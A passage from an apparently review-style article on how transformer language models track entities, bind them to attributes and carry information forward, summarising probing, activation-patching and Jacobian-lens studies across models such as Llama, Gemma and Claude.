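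The evidence from probes and patching matched this method. Probes could decode longer sequences at each successive layer, with the length growing roughly exponentially. The researchers also changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations from the beginning of the sequence up to some point. In deeper layers, they had to restore exponentially longer stretches to recover the original answer. As a shortcut, some models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. None of the models seemed to simulate the rearrangements one by one.

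By the last layers, each position in these models contains an up-to-date account of where everything is. Transformers can therefore keep the kind of record that Tang and colleagues failed to find, but this result is consistent with the local view. The models were trained to give the whole state after every rearrangement, so the whole state was relevant at every position. In the box task, only one box matters, and it isn't identified until the end.

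The shell game also gives a model no easy alternative to updating its record as it reads, because the rearrangements have to be combined in order. With boxes, a model can usually find the contents of one by collecting sentences in any order. Tang and colleagues suggest that names also matter, because "Remove the coin from Box 2" contains a word that attention can search for, while a rearrangement refers only to places in a row. The shell game has fewer possible states too, since three objects have 6 possible orders and five have 120, while ten objects in seven boxes have more than 280 million possible arrangements.

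Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in natural language. Their models were accurate up to about the length of the training sequences and then got much worse, so what they learned may not extend to a long story.

### Why good answers don't reveal the mechanism

Some of the shell-game models learned the odd-or-even shortcut and others did not, even when they differed only in the order of their training data. Both kinds answered correctly on sequences of ordinary length. If models trained on the same task can reach the same answers in different ways, a high score on a tracking test can't show whether a model keeps a running record.

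Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) report high scores on more natural texts in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*. Their short stories describe someone tidying a room and moving things like keys and letters between containers. In the main test for models, the story continues with the character picking up an object from either the correct container or a wrong one, and the model passes if it gives the correct version a higher probability. People who took a similar test, choosing between two answers, were right 79.3 percent of the time. The Pythia models scored from 53.5 percent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 percent at 12 billion, and reached human level at 410 million. According to Drożdż and Heilbron, earlier studies found that text-only models of up to 175 billion parameters failed the box task completely.

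But a model could pass this test without updating anything. In the published examples, the correct container is always the destination in the last sentence that moves the object, so an attention head could find that sentence and copy the destination. In some examples, the wrong container never appears in the story, so a preference for containers already mentioned would also work. In the box task, the model has to say what a container holds, which requires a search through every sentence that might have affected it. This difference may explain much of the gap between the two sets of results.

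The human comparison is also uneven, because people had up to 40 seconds to read each story before the question and seem to have answered from memory, whereas a transformer can attend to the story while it answers. A model can therefore do well without the record of the situation that a person would need.

Drożdż and Heilbron did rule out the possibility that the models were relying on what people usually keep in drawers. When they replaced the objects with made-up words or with improbable things such as volcanoes, accuracy changed by no more than 3 percentage points. Both people and the smaller models did worse when the stories had more objects and containers. This might mean that the models represent the situation much as people do, but extra objects also give a lookup more chances to find the wrong sentence. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that a model's outputs can't show which algorithm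 produced them.

### What a failed probe leaves open

The global probes tested only for a linear record that is complete in a single vector. They could have missed a nonlinear record. For example, the model might mark an object and its box with the same binding ID, and a linear probe can't in general check whether two IDs match. The probes could also have missed part of a record that keeps different boxes in separate slots, as Bogdan and Lindsey found for characters.

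Limited data might also have contributed. The researchers trained the probes on about 5,000 sentences, in which a particular object can't have been in a particular box very often. But the local probes had similarly few positive examples and did much better, so limited data is unlikely to be the main explanation.

A record could also be spread over several positions. In a sense it always is, since the sentences about the boxes jointly contain everything needed to answer. But the local view predicts that the model combines these pieces only when asked, so a spread-out record would support the persistent-record view only if later positions contained partly combined versions. One could test for these by adding a few unrelated sentences after the last operation and blocking attention from the question to all the text before those sentences. If the model still answered correctly about Box 1, the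 positions of the unrelated sentences would have to contain a usable record.

Box lists are also an unusually poor test for a lasting record. The seven boxes are equally important, their contents are arbitrary, and nothing in the text depends on them until the question, so keeping a record of them all would be of little use to a model. A story usually has a few important characters whose situation affects much of what happens next. A record of Mara would take up much less space than a record of seven boxes, and her name is likely to come up again. The failure to find a full inventory is good evidence that these models don't keep track of everything, but a model might still keep a record of Mara and her lamp.

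## At which layers entities are matched with their attributes

A model that looks facts up when it needs them must match them to the right entity. Suppose the lighthouse story also mentioned a reckless fisherman. From the word "she", attention can reach both "patient" and "reckless", so the model needs a way to determine which trait belongs to Mara. A common claim is that models do this binding in their later layers. If so, a researcher who examines only earlier layers will find people and traits without the links between them, and might wrongly conclude that the model has lost the links.

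Matching an entity with its attribute takes three steps, which could happen at different layers. The model has to mark the two as a pair, pass the marker to the position where the attribute is needed, and retrieve the attribute.

### Binding IDs

Much of the evidence that models mark which attribute belongs to which entity comes from Feng and Steinhardt's *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They gave Meta's older LLaMA-30b model short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked it which city each person lives in.

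They proposed that the model gives the *k*-th pair in a text an abstract marker, the *binding ID* *k*, which doesn't depend on the words in the pair. The activations at an entity *e* and its attribute *a* are then functions of the word and the ID, $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$, and nothing else in them affects the answer. To answer a question about *e*, the model looks for the attribute with the same *k*. A stronger version of the hypothesis says that the model simply adds the ID to the word:

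$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The hypothesis makes two predictions. *Factorizability* means that researchers can exchange one member of a pair without changing the rest. If they replace the activations at "France" with those at "Italy" from the first sentence of another text, the model should place Alice in Rome and Bob still in Bangkok. *Position independence* means that the model finds an attribute by its ID, not its place in the text. Because the model applies position as a separate adjustment when it computes attention, the researchers could make it treat France's activations as if they came second and Thailand's as if they came first, which should not change the answers.

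Both predictions held. Moving the people had almost no effect, and moving the countries only slightly favoured whichever country came later, regardless of who lived there.

To test the addition, the researchers estimated the difference between the IDs of the second and first pairs, $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$, by averaging over 500 samples. They added it to the activations at "France" and subtracted it from those at "Thailand", which should exchange the IDs but leave the countries alone. They did the same for the people. Accuracy here means agreement with the original text:

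| IDs the researchers exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is strong evidence for the hypothesis. If the exchange had merely damaged the model, a second exchange would not have repaired the damage. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

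IDs taken from one task often work in another. In texts with three pairs, where guessing gives 33 percent accuracy, IDs from three other tasks gave 71 to 87 percent, while the task's own IDs gave 88 percent. IDs from a task about biographies gave only 47 percent, and the researchers found one question-answering task where the model bound entities to attributes in a different way. They also found that the model confuses pairs whose ID vectors are close together.

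None of this shows where in the network binding happens, because the researchers replaced the activations at all layers together.

### Lookbacks

Later researchers found that these markers encode order of mention, and called them *ordering IDs*. This is compatible with position independence because the model adds the label "second" to an activation when it processes the second entity, and the label stays there if a researcher later moves the activation. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), earlier analyses found that the ordering information forms in intermediate layers at the entity's tokens and then moves to the last position.

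*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) locates the steps in more detail. In one of its stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, has to answer a question about what one of them believes a container holds, such as what Carla believes is in the cup.

The researchers call the underlying mechanism a *lookback*. It starts from a *source reference*, here the ordering IDs at "Carla" and "cup", which mark them as the second character and the second object. Attention copies this reference to two places. One copy goes to "coffee", where it acts as an *address* beside a *payload*, the information the model may need later. The other copy travels through the words "Carla" and "cup" in the question to the last position, where it acts as a *pointer*. The pointer produces a query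 that matches the key produced by the address, so attention goes to "coffee" and brings back the payload.

The model performs two lookbacks in a row. The payload of the first is another ordering ID, which identifies the answer as the second drink. This ID becomes the pointer for the second lookback, whose payload is the word "coffee".

| What the researchers located | Position | Layers (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
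| Ordering IDs of the character and object | "Carla" and "cup" in the story | 20–34 |
| Address, and the drink's ordering ID | "coffee" | 33–38 |
| Pointer to the second drink | Last position | 34–52 |
| Retrieval of the word "coffee" | Last position | 52–56 |

These ranges are the layers at which patching had the expected effect. The range for "Carla" ends at layer 34 because other positions have copied the ID by then, so changing the original no longer has that effect. The ID might well remain at "Carla" in later layers.

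The experiment on the last position best shows the difference between passing and fetching. The researchers wrote a second story with new drinks and the characters and objects in reverse order, so that the correct answer was "tea", the first drink in that story. They then copied the last position's activation from this story into the run on the original, where the correct answer was "coffee". The model should output "tea" if the activation contained the answer, and "beer", which is wrong for both stories, if it contained only a pointer to the first drink. Copying the activation at layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and copying it after layer 56 produced "tea". So for more than a fifth of the network's layers, the last position contained the location of the answer but not the answer.

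Each experiment used 80 pairs of very simple stories, all of which the model had answered correctly. But the pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The researchers found preliminary signs of it in a more varied set of stories, where the pointer to the answer worked at layers 33 to 51. However, its directions there were quite different, so a probe for the pointer in one kind of story might miss it in another.

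### Finding one entry in a long list

With two characters, order of mention is enough to identify the right one. *Mixing Mechanisms* examined lists of up to 20 groups of entities and found that models combine three kinds of pointer:

- A *positional* pointer refers to a place in the list, such as the second group.
- A *lexical* pointer refers to the group that contains the word in the question.
- A *reflexive* pointer refers directly to the answer word.

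To distinguish them, the researchers designed pairs of texts for which each pointer would lead to a different answer. In one example, the original list says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the other text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the activation at the last position from the second text into the first:

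| What the copied activation points to | Answer the model should give |
|---|---|
| The second pair | Jam |
| The pair with Ann in it | Ale |
| The word "pie" | Pie |

In lists of 20 groups, the positional pointer almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the position it indicated, so the pointer seems to become less precise there rather than disappear. Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the model confuses nearby ID vectors might explain this, if neighbouring groups in a long list get similar IDs.

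In the middle of the list, the model relied more on the other two pointers, and the choice between them depended on word order. In "Tim loves tea", information can pass from "Tim" to "tea" but not back. If the question is what Tim loves, a lexical pointer works, because "tea" carries a copy of "Tim" that attention can match. If the question is who loves tea, the model needs a reflexive pointer, because "Tim" carries no copy of "tea" to match. The word "tea" carries this pointer to "Tim", and the model retrieves it through the word "tea" in the question and then follows it to the name.

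The researchers checked that a simple formula combining the three pointers reproduces the model's predictions. The score of group *i* is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three pointers indicate, and each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ varies with the position in the list, and the lexical and reflexive weights also depend on position. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, the formula scored about 0.95. A model with only an exact positional pointer scored 0.44, which is worse than treating all groups as equally likely.

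Another experiment confirmed that the reflexive pointer is distinct from the answer itself. The researchers changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original list. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the last layer before retrieval, because the pointer had nothing to point to, but it did when they patched the next layer. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B therefore seems to retrieve the answer between layers 18 and 19 of 26.

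### What happens when researchers block attention

Patching shows where information is sufficient to change an answer, while blocking attention shows which connections the model needs. *Mixing Mechanisms* used problems such as "Which box is the medicine in?" and found that accuracy fell from 98 to 37 percent when the researchers blocked one connection in layers 11 to 16. The model was almost certainly Gemma-2-2B, because the passage reporting this result compares the layers with results for that model, though it doesn't name the model used.

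The blocked connection runs from the last position to the word "medicine" in the question, not to the box in the list. The experiment therefore shows that the marker reaches the last position in layers 11 to 16, but leaves open when the model finds the right box.

The researchers also blocked connections to the token right after "medicine":

| Blocked connections | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
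| Last position to the next token | about 97% |
| Last position to "medicine" | 37% |
| Last position to "medicine" and to the next token | 8% |
| Last position to "medicine", and next token to "medicine" | 6% |

The next token evidently contains a copy of the marker. This copy makes little difference while "medicine" is available, but it accounts for most of the correct answers that remain when "medicine" is unavailable. Bogdan and Lindsey's work on slots left open whether a model can use a copy at a later position after losing access to the original. Here it can, at least for a marker copied to the next token.

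The relevant connection for fetching is the one from the last position to the answer word in the list. When the researchers patched in a reflexive pointer and blocked this connection, the model did not give the word the pointer indicated. When they patched one layer later, blocking it made no difference, because the word had already reached the last position. The model therefore seems to fetch the answer directly from the answer's token.

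Finally, the researchers blocked attention from "medicine" in the question to the list. For questions that need a reflexive pointer, blocking layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6 percent. For questions that can use a lexical pointer, accuracy stayed at 90 percent even when they blocked all the entities in the list at every layer, since the word in the question is itself the pointer. So even within one model, the depth at which a step happens can depend on whether the question asks for the first or the last item of a pair.

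### Binding in small networks trained for it

Pretrained models also use their layers for many other tasks, which might affect the layers at which they bind entities to attributes. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained 12-layer transformers from scratch only on binding. A typical input had the form "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and the correct next token was "tall". The entities and attributes were arbitrary tokens, paired anew in each sequence, so memorizing pairs would not help.

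To test for binding IDs, they changed the activation at the final token, which names the entity the question is about. They subtracted the average activation for questions about the first pair and added the average for questions about the second, or the reverse. They computed these averages from half of the entities and tested them on the other half. The intervention made the model give the other entity's attribute in 100 percent of cases.

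The rate was lower when the training data allowed shortcuts. It fell to 44 percent if each token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute during training, and to 23 percent with a vocabulary of five tokens. A plain feed-forward network that received the whole sequence at once also reached 100 percent, so attention was not essential. Binding IDs may therefore be a natural solution for any network that has to pair varied things, which would explain why they appear in unrelated families of language models.

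Li and Webb also identified the layers in which these steps occur. In both "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice", the answer is "friendly", but Alice's pair comes first in one and second in the other. If an attention head carries the marker "first pair", copying its output from the first sequence into the second should make the model answer "tall". The heads with this effect were concentrated in the first layer. To find the heads that carry the attribute itself, they swapped "friendly" and "tall" and left the names in place. Those heads were spread over the third to seventh layers.

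The marker again appeared before the content, but both appeared in much earlier layers than in the pretrained models. The early layers have little else to compute in a sequence of five tokens.

### Whether "later layers" is right

| Step | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker present at the entity from | Layer 20 of 80 (25%) | Layer 6 or 12 of 26 (23% or 46%) | Not located |
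| Marker reaches the position that needs it | By layer 34 (43%) | Layers 11–16 (42–62%) | First layer of 12 |
| Content arrives | Layers 52–56 (65–70%) | Layers 18–19 (69–73%) | Third to seventh layers (25–58%) |

In Gemma, layer 6 is for reflexive pointers and layer 12 for the other two.

The claim that entities are matched with their attributes in "later layers" is right for fetching the content in the two pretrained models, but wrong for marking the pair, which begins well before halfway. Even fetching happens in what count here as the middle layers, which leaves more than a quarter of the network for processing the answer. The claim probably seems plausible because researchers often look for when the answer appears at the last position, which is the end of the process.

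Other results fit this order. In Sofroniew and colleagues' passages about two people, the representation of the correct person's emotion at the word "her" grew stronger from early to late layers, as expected if the model first identified the person and then retrieved the emotion. Steele and colleagues found that the model uses separate sets of directions to represent the colour of an object in a painting and to select between the painting and reality. The colour is represented at the word that states it and the selection at the later mention of the object. A few heads in late layers then write the selected colour to the output.

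The order of the steps matters more than the exact percentages, which come from a handful of models tested on short, artificial texts. A step might happen at a different depth when a sentence is harder to parse.

### Can differences in depth explain the disagreements?

The studies of persistence read activations at a range of depths, and most of them at a single layer:

| Study | Model | Layer | Relative depth | Token position |
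|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lubana and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 12 of 26 | 46% | Throughout the text |
| Lubana and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 26 of 32 | 81% | Throughout the text |
| Luo and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 12 of 26 | 46% | Throughout the text |
| Luo and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 8 of 12 | 67% | Throughout the text |
| Forum study of slow directions | Gemma-2-2B | 12 of 26 | 46% | Throughout the text |
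| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Number not public | about 67% | Throughout the text, and just before the reply |
| Bogdan and Lindsey | Qwen3-32B | 45 of 64 | 70% | Full stops |
| Tang and colleagues | CodeLlama-13B | All 40 | 0–100% | Last token before the answer |
| Tang and colleagues | CodeLlama-13B | Last of 40 | 100% | Box numbers in the operations |
| Steele and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 34 of 36 | 94% | Later mention of the object |
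| Steele and colleagues | Pythia-2.8b | 19 of 32 | 59% | Later mention of the object |
| Steele and colleagues | Falcon3-3B | 13 of 22 | 59% | Later mention of the object |
| Feng and Steinhardt | LLaMA-30b | All together | Not separated | Entities and attributes |
| Prakash and colleagues | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 20–56 of 80 | 25–70% | Names, objects, drinks and last position |
| *Mixing Mechanisms* | Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 6–19 of 26 | 23–73% | Entities and last position |
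| Li and Webb | Small transformer | 1st, and 3rd–7th, of 12 | 8%, and 25–58% | Last position |

The rows for Steele and colleagues give the layers where they intervened. They chose layer 34 in Qwen because interventions worked best there, but used a rule of thumb for the other two models.

What a probe finds can depend on the layer it reads. Li and Webb showed this with a second task, in which a model saw a pattern such as ABA or ABB and had to complete another example of it. At the final position, probes in the first five layers detected which role a token played in the pattern. From the eighth layer on, they detected whether that token was the correct answer. Researchers who each probed a different layer of this network could therefore reach opposite conclusions about what it represents at that position.

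Differences in layer might also explain the disagreement over persistence. Three of the results supporting a lasting record come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, before the model has retrieved the answer to a question. Sofroniew and colleagues read a layer about two thirds of the way up, where a model may be retrieving whatever matters for the current words. Perhaps a general record of the text dominates in the first half of the network and local content dominates in the second.

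However, several results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Luo and colleagues found persistent features at layer 8 of 12 in Pythia-160M, the same relative depth as in the emotion study. Bogdan and Lindsey could decode the previous character's trait at a slightly greater relative depth. In Sofroniew and colleagues' own experiment with the anniversary party, the effect of the opening lasted through the shared words in late layers but not in early ones, the reverse of what the explanation predicts. Tang and colleagues tried every layer at the last token and didn't find the contents of all the boxes.

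Depth probably explains two results from late layers. Lubana and colleagues' predictable part plays a smaller role in Llama-3.1-8B, and Tang and colleagues' probes fail at the box numbers.

The studies also looked for different kinds of content at different token positions. These differences seem more important than depth, but no study has varied them one at a time. Measuring topic, mention and attributes at every layer and position in one model, on one set of passages, would help a great deal.

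### An entity can be retrievable without being present

If the lighthouse passage works like the story about Bob and Carla, the model would mark Mara and "patient" as a pair in the opening sentence. At "she", it would form a pointer to Mara, and attention would follow that pointer back to her sentence. The address that the pointer matches and the payload that attention retrieves would both stay at the early tokens, so the tokens in the storm sentences would not have to contain either.

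The swap experiments give this some support. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at a country, they left the later activations unchanged, including any traces of the original country. The model still answered according to the replacement. If it had relied on a copy at the later positions, it would have kept giving the old answer. But their texts were only two sentences long, and a model might always use the activations at the country itself, even when later positions contain a copy.

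Longer texts don't seem to require a different mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* reports that the three pointers still explained the model's answers with up to 500 tokens of filler sentences between one group and the next. With the most filler, about 10,000 tokens in all, the positional pointer became almost useless for the first half of the list, except for the first group. That exception would apply to Mara, the first character in her story.

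A model can handle changes by updating markers. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied texts in which the pairings change, such as when someone moves an object between boxes. In Gemma and Llama models, they identified a small set of attention heads that pass on the binding information and use the updated version to retrieve an attribute when a question names the entity. The information appears in both the queries and keys of these heads in Gemma, but mainly in the keys in Llama. If this is how models usually follow changes, a later position might carry an up-to-date pointer to an attribute rather than the attribute itself.

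That possibility makes it harder to choose between the views. A marker meaning "the first person mentioned" takes much less space than a description of Mara, and the copy at the token after "medicine" shows that markers can spread to neighbouring positions. If such a marker were present at "thunder", the persistent-record view would be right in a weak sense, even though a probe for patience would detect nothing. None of these studies tested for markers in the filler between entities. One could train a probe on the ordering IDs at people's names and apply it to the storm sentences, though the IDs may be encoded in different directions there.

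Patching only the storm sentences could also miss a marker. Prakash and colleagues, for example, studied stories that state whether one character can see the other, and replaced activations with those from a story in which the character could. Replacing them at the sentence about seeing changed the answer up to layer 23, and replacing them at the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between these layers, only making both replacements together changed it. The sentence probably contained an address and the later tokens a matching pointer, so changing only one of them broke the match. If the storm sentences contained a pointer to Mara's sentence, replacing only their activations might also have no effect on the answer.

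## What a model carries forward while it writes

While writing the storm sentences in the lighthouse story, a model could carry forward a *record* of Mara, who has already appeared, and a *plan*, such as returning to her once the thunder has passed. It needs neither to write the next few words about wind and waves, so it carries either one only if its activations hold more than those words require.

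### Whether everything present serves the next token

Training can favour storing information at "wind" that helps only when the model reaches "she". This is because the training objective adds up the errors on every token of the text, and attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones.

In June 2026, a researcher posted on an online forum about testing the opposite hypothesis, that a feature is in the residual stream if and only if predicting the next token requires it. The researcher trained small transformers on seven kinds of sequence and published predictions for two of them before training.

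One of these networks learned paths through mazes on an eight-by-eight grid. The next step depends on the current cell and the goal, so late in a path the network no longer needs the starting cell. The researcher predicted that a probe for the starting cell would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one. The difference was 0.15 (0.20 against 0.05). The other network was trained on logs of requests to a web server. The researcher predicted that it would not represent how many large responses a session had contained so far, but a probe for this count scored 0.29 higher than the untrained baseline, or 0.22 higher after controlling for position in the session.

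Both predictions failed because the networks represented something the hypothesis said would be absent. After the maze result, the researcher had added a second mechanism, in which attention copies distinctive early items forward whether or not they are useful. This mechanism correctly predicted that the size of a session's first request would stay decodable. It might also explain why the first character stayed decodable in Bogdan and Lindsey's lists.

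This is thin evidence about language models. The networks had at most 13 million parameters and didn't process ordinary prose, and the researcher doesn't claim the results extend to large models. Trained networks also represent the current cell better than untrained ones, and because the current cell partly indicates where the path began, this might account for part of the maze result.

### The Jacobian lens

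Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for content of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, which they introduce in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer $\ell$, they computed the matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at position *t* and layer $\ell$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the residual stream at the top of the network, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the first would change the second. The researchers averaged it over positions in a thousand texts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply $W_U$, the matrix that produces the model's own next-token scores:

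$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation tends, on average, to make the model say it.

Averaging over texts matters because one text shows only one use of a concept. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, and its representation of the spider then makes "8" more likely. A derivative from this text alone would link that representation to "8". The model uses the same representation differently in other texts, but across them it makes the model more likely to mention spiders. The average also includes later positions, so a direction can count as "spider" even if the model would say the word many tokens later. The lens finds what a model is disposed to mention in general, though the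 model may not mention it in the current text.

The readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the network. From about 38 to 92 percent of the way up, they were usually recognizable concepts, and in the last few layers they switched to the next token. In the middle range, the top-ranked word stayed the same at nearby positions more often than chance, so at least some of this content lasts longer than a word.

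### Holding a concept while writing something else

When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, the model wrote only the five numbers. In the middle layers, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". The progress markers could help determine when the model stops, but the words about introspection seem to contribute nothing to the numbers.

Other experiments tested this more systematically by having the model copy a sentence. The researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange" across a range of layers, until the final layers switched to the rest of the word. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The target almost never appeared when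 the prompt didn't refer to it. The model doesn't need to represent oranges to copy a sentence about a painting, so this is good evidence that a model can hold content that its next words don't need.

An author doesn't usually tell a model to concentrate on Mara, but the instruction may matter less than it seems. Merely naming the concept in the prompt made it appear on most trials, nearly as often as telling the model to focus on it. It appeared much less often when the model was told that the concept was irrelevant.

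This result favours the persistent-record view, but a trial counted as a success if the concept ranked first at any one layer and token of the copied sentence, so the concept could come and go. In one example, the model had to think about citrus fruits and farm animals together. Both concepts were present at "ook" in "crookedly" but absent at "on". Calculation also seems to displace other content. Where either the fruit or the answer to the sum was present, both were present only 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent expected by chance.

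### Effects on the next word

Some of what the lens detects makes little difference to the words that follow. When the model read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts whatever the task was. Replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one changed the model's answer when it was asked which language the passage was in, but when it was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

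Gurnee and colleagues also removed the 1 percent of middle-layer attention heads that best relay these directions between positions. At the most affected layers, this replaced about a third of the 25 top-ranked words, compared with 14 percent when they removed random heads. But the model's most likely next token changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for random heads. Much of this content evidently comes from earlier positions and has little immediate effect on the output.

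However, the lens doesn't show everything the model uses. The model counts the characters in each line to break lines at the right width, but this count appeared in the readouts only when a question required it. Even if "patient" were missing from the readouts during the storm, the activations might still contain it in another form.

### How much fits at once

About 25 lens directions were active at a typical position in the middle layers, and together they accounted for less than 10 percent of the variance of the activations. The number of separate ideas is smaller, because several directions can represent one idea. To estimate it, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of the words were among the top 25. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were in the top 25 in at least one middle layer, but only one or two were at any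 single layer.

Lists from one category gave a very different result. After the model had read a few animals, nearly all 80 animal words on the list were present in the readout, including those it had not yet read. The model was representing the category, which appeared in the readout as the names of its members. A word's presence in the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model remembers that word. The unread words are a useful baseline, because if the model has a record of "shark", that word should rank higher than animals that have not appeared.

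When a list changed category, the model's representations of the earlier words disappeared within a few items. They lasted much longer within a category, so the change of category cleared them, not the number of tokens. If the same happens in stories, the model should keep representing the sea through the storm sentences but could stop representing Mara as soon as the wind rises. However, the model was reading these lists, not writing them, and nothing in a list of words suggests that an earlier item will come up again.

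Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired it. In that theory, information becomes conscious when a *global workspace* makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggest that the 25 directions may amount to a single state of mind. They also point out that self-sustaining activity keeps the contents of the brain's workspace in place, and that the model largely lacks such activity. Gurnee and colleagues agree that attention leaves the model with less need to maintain anything, and they expect the contents of its workspace to change more abruptly from one token to the next than human thoughts do. This architectural argument supports the local view, and the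 lists that change category fit it.

### Names

The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can't directly represent a name that spans several tokens. For Tchaikovsky, it has a direction only for the fragment "tch", which many other words could share. A minor character with an unusual name could therefore be present in the activations but missing from the readout.

Researchers built a *template lens* for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the model's activations at the ends of passages where that word would naturally come next. They then found the direction, or template, that best separates these passages from ones leading to other words. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. The same method could produce a direction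 for a character's name.

Such a direction would come from places where the name is about to appear, so activity at the full stops in the storm passage might show only that the model is predicting "Mara" as the next word. The lens also treats concepts as an unstructured collection, so it can't show binding.

### Rhymes planned in advance

Poems show whether a model plans specific words in advance. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Claude then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it.

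This planning seems to vary between models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied rhyming couplets in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line, which came eight tokens after the line break on average. In the largest model they tested from each family, a probe at the line break did much better than one at the words the model then wrote. In a control test on ordinary text, probes predicting a word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Models don't seem to prepare specific words that far ahead unless something like a rhyme requires it.

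Ma and Rui tested whether the models use the rhyme information at the line break by replacing the activation there with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 percent of the completed lines then followed the new rhyme, with the largest effect at layer 33 of 62. In every other model, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, this had almost no effect, but replacing the activation at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme. These models still relied on that word, even though a probe could decode the coming rhyme at the line break.

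In Gemma-3-27B, the last word of the first line controlled the rhyme in early layers, and the line break took over around layer 30. Much of this transfer depended on five attention heads. Replacing their output at the line break with the output they produce when the first line ends differently changed the rhyme in 57 percent of completions. The patching experiments used only five pairs of couplets with 20 samples each, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the models is clear.

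The most informative result about persistence may be that the rhyme was harder to decode once the second line had begun. The information was concentrated at two positions from which attention could retrieve it. If the model had copied its plan from word to word, the probes should have kept working until the rhyme. It is also unclear how much of the decoded information was a plan. The first line determines the sound of the rhyme, so a probe at the line break could do well by detecting a record of "night" and predicting a common rhyme.

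### Events later in a story

Stories are closer to the lighthouse passage, and a model has more freedom in writing them. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked four open models to write a long story, 500 times each, and saved their activations as they wrote. Another language model marked the main events, about 12 per story, and labelled each as changing a character's inner state, a relationship, the outside world, or more than one of these. In a check of 30 stories, at least two of the three human judges accepted 92 percent of the events.

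The researchers then trained probes at the end of each event to predict the labels of later events. They scored the probes by average precision, which is high when a probe ranks events with a label above events without it. They compared the probes with two baselines. The first was a constant guess based on how common each label is. The second was a pair of predictors that used only the text so far, which a separate model embedded all at once for one predictor and event by event for the other.

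| Model | Score for the next event | Gain over constant guess | Gain over the better text predictor | Events ahead with a significant gain over constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.701 | 0.229 | 0.090 | 1–5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.643 | 0.213 | 0.041 | 1–7 and 9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.754 | 0.282 | 0.081 | 1–9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.656 | 0.190 | 0.081 | 1–4 and 6 |

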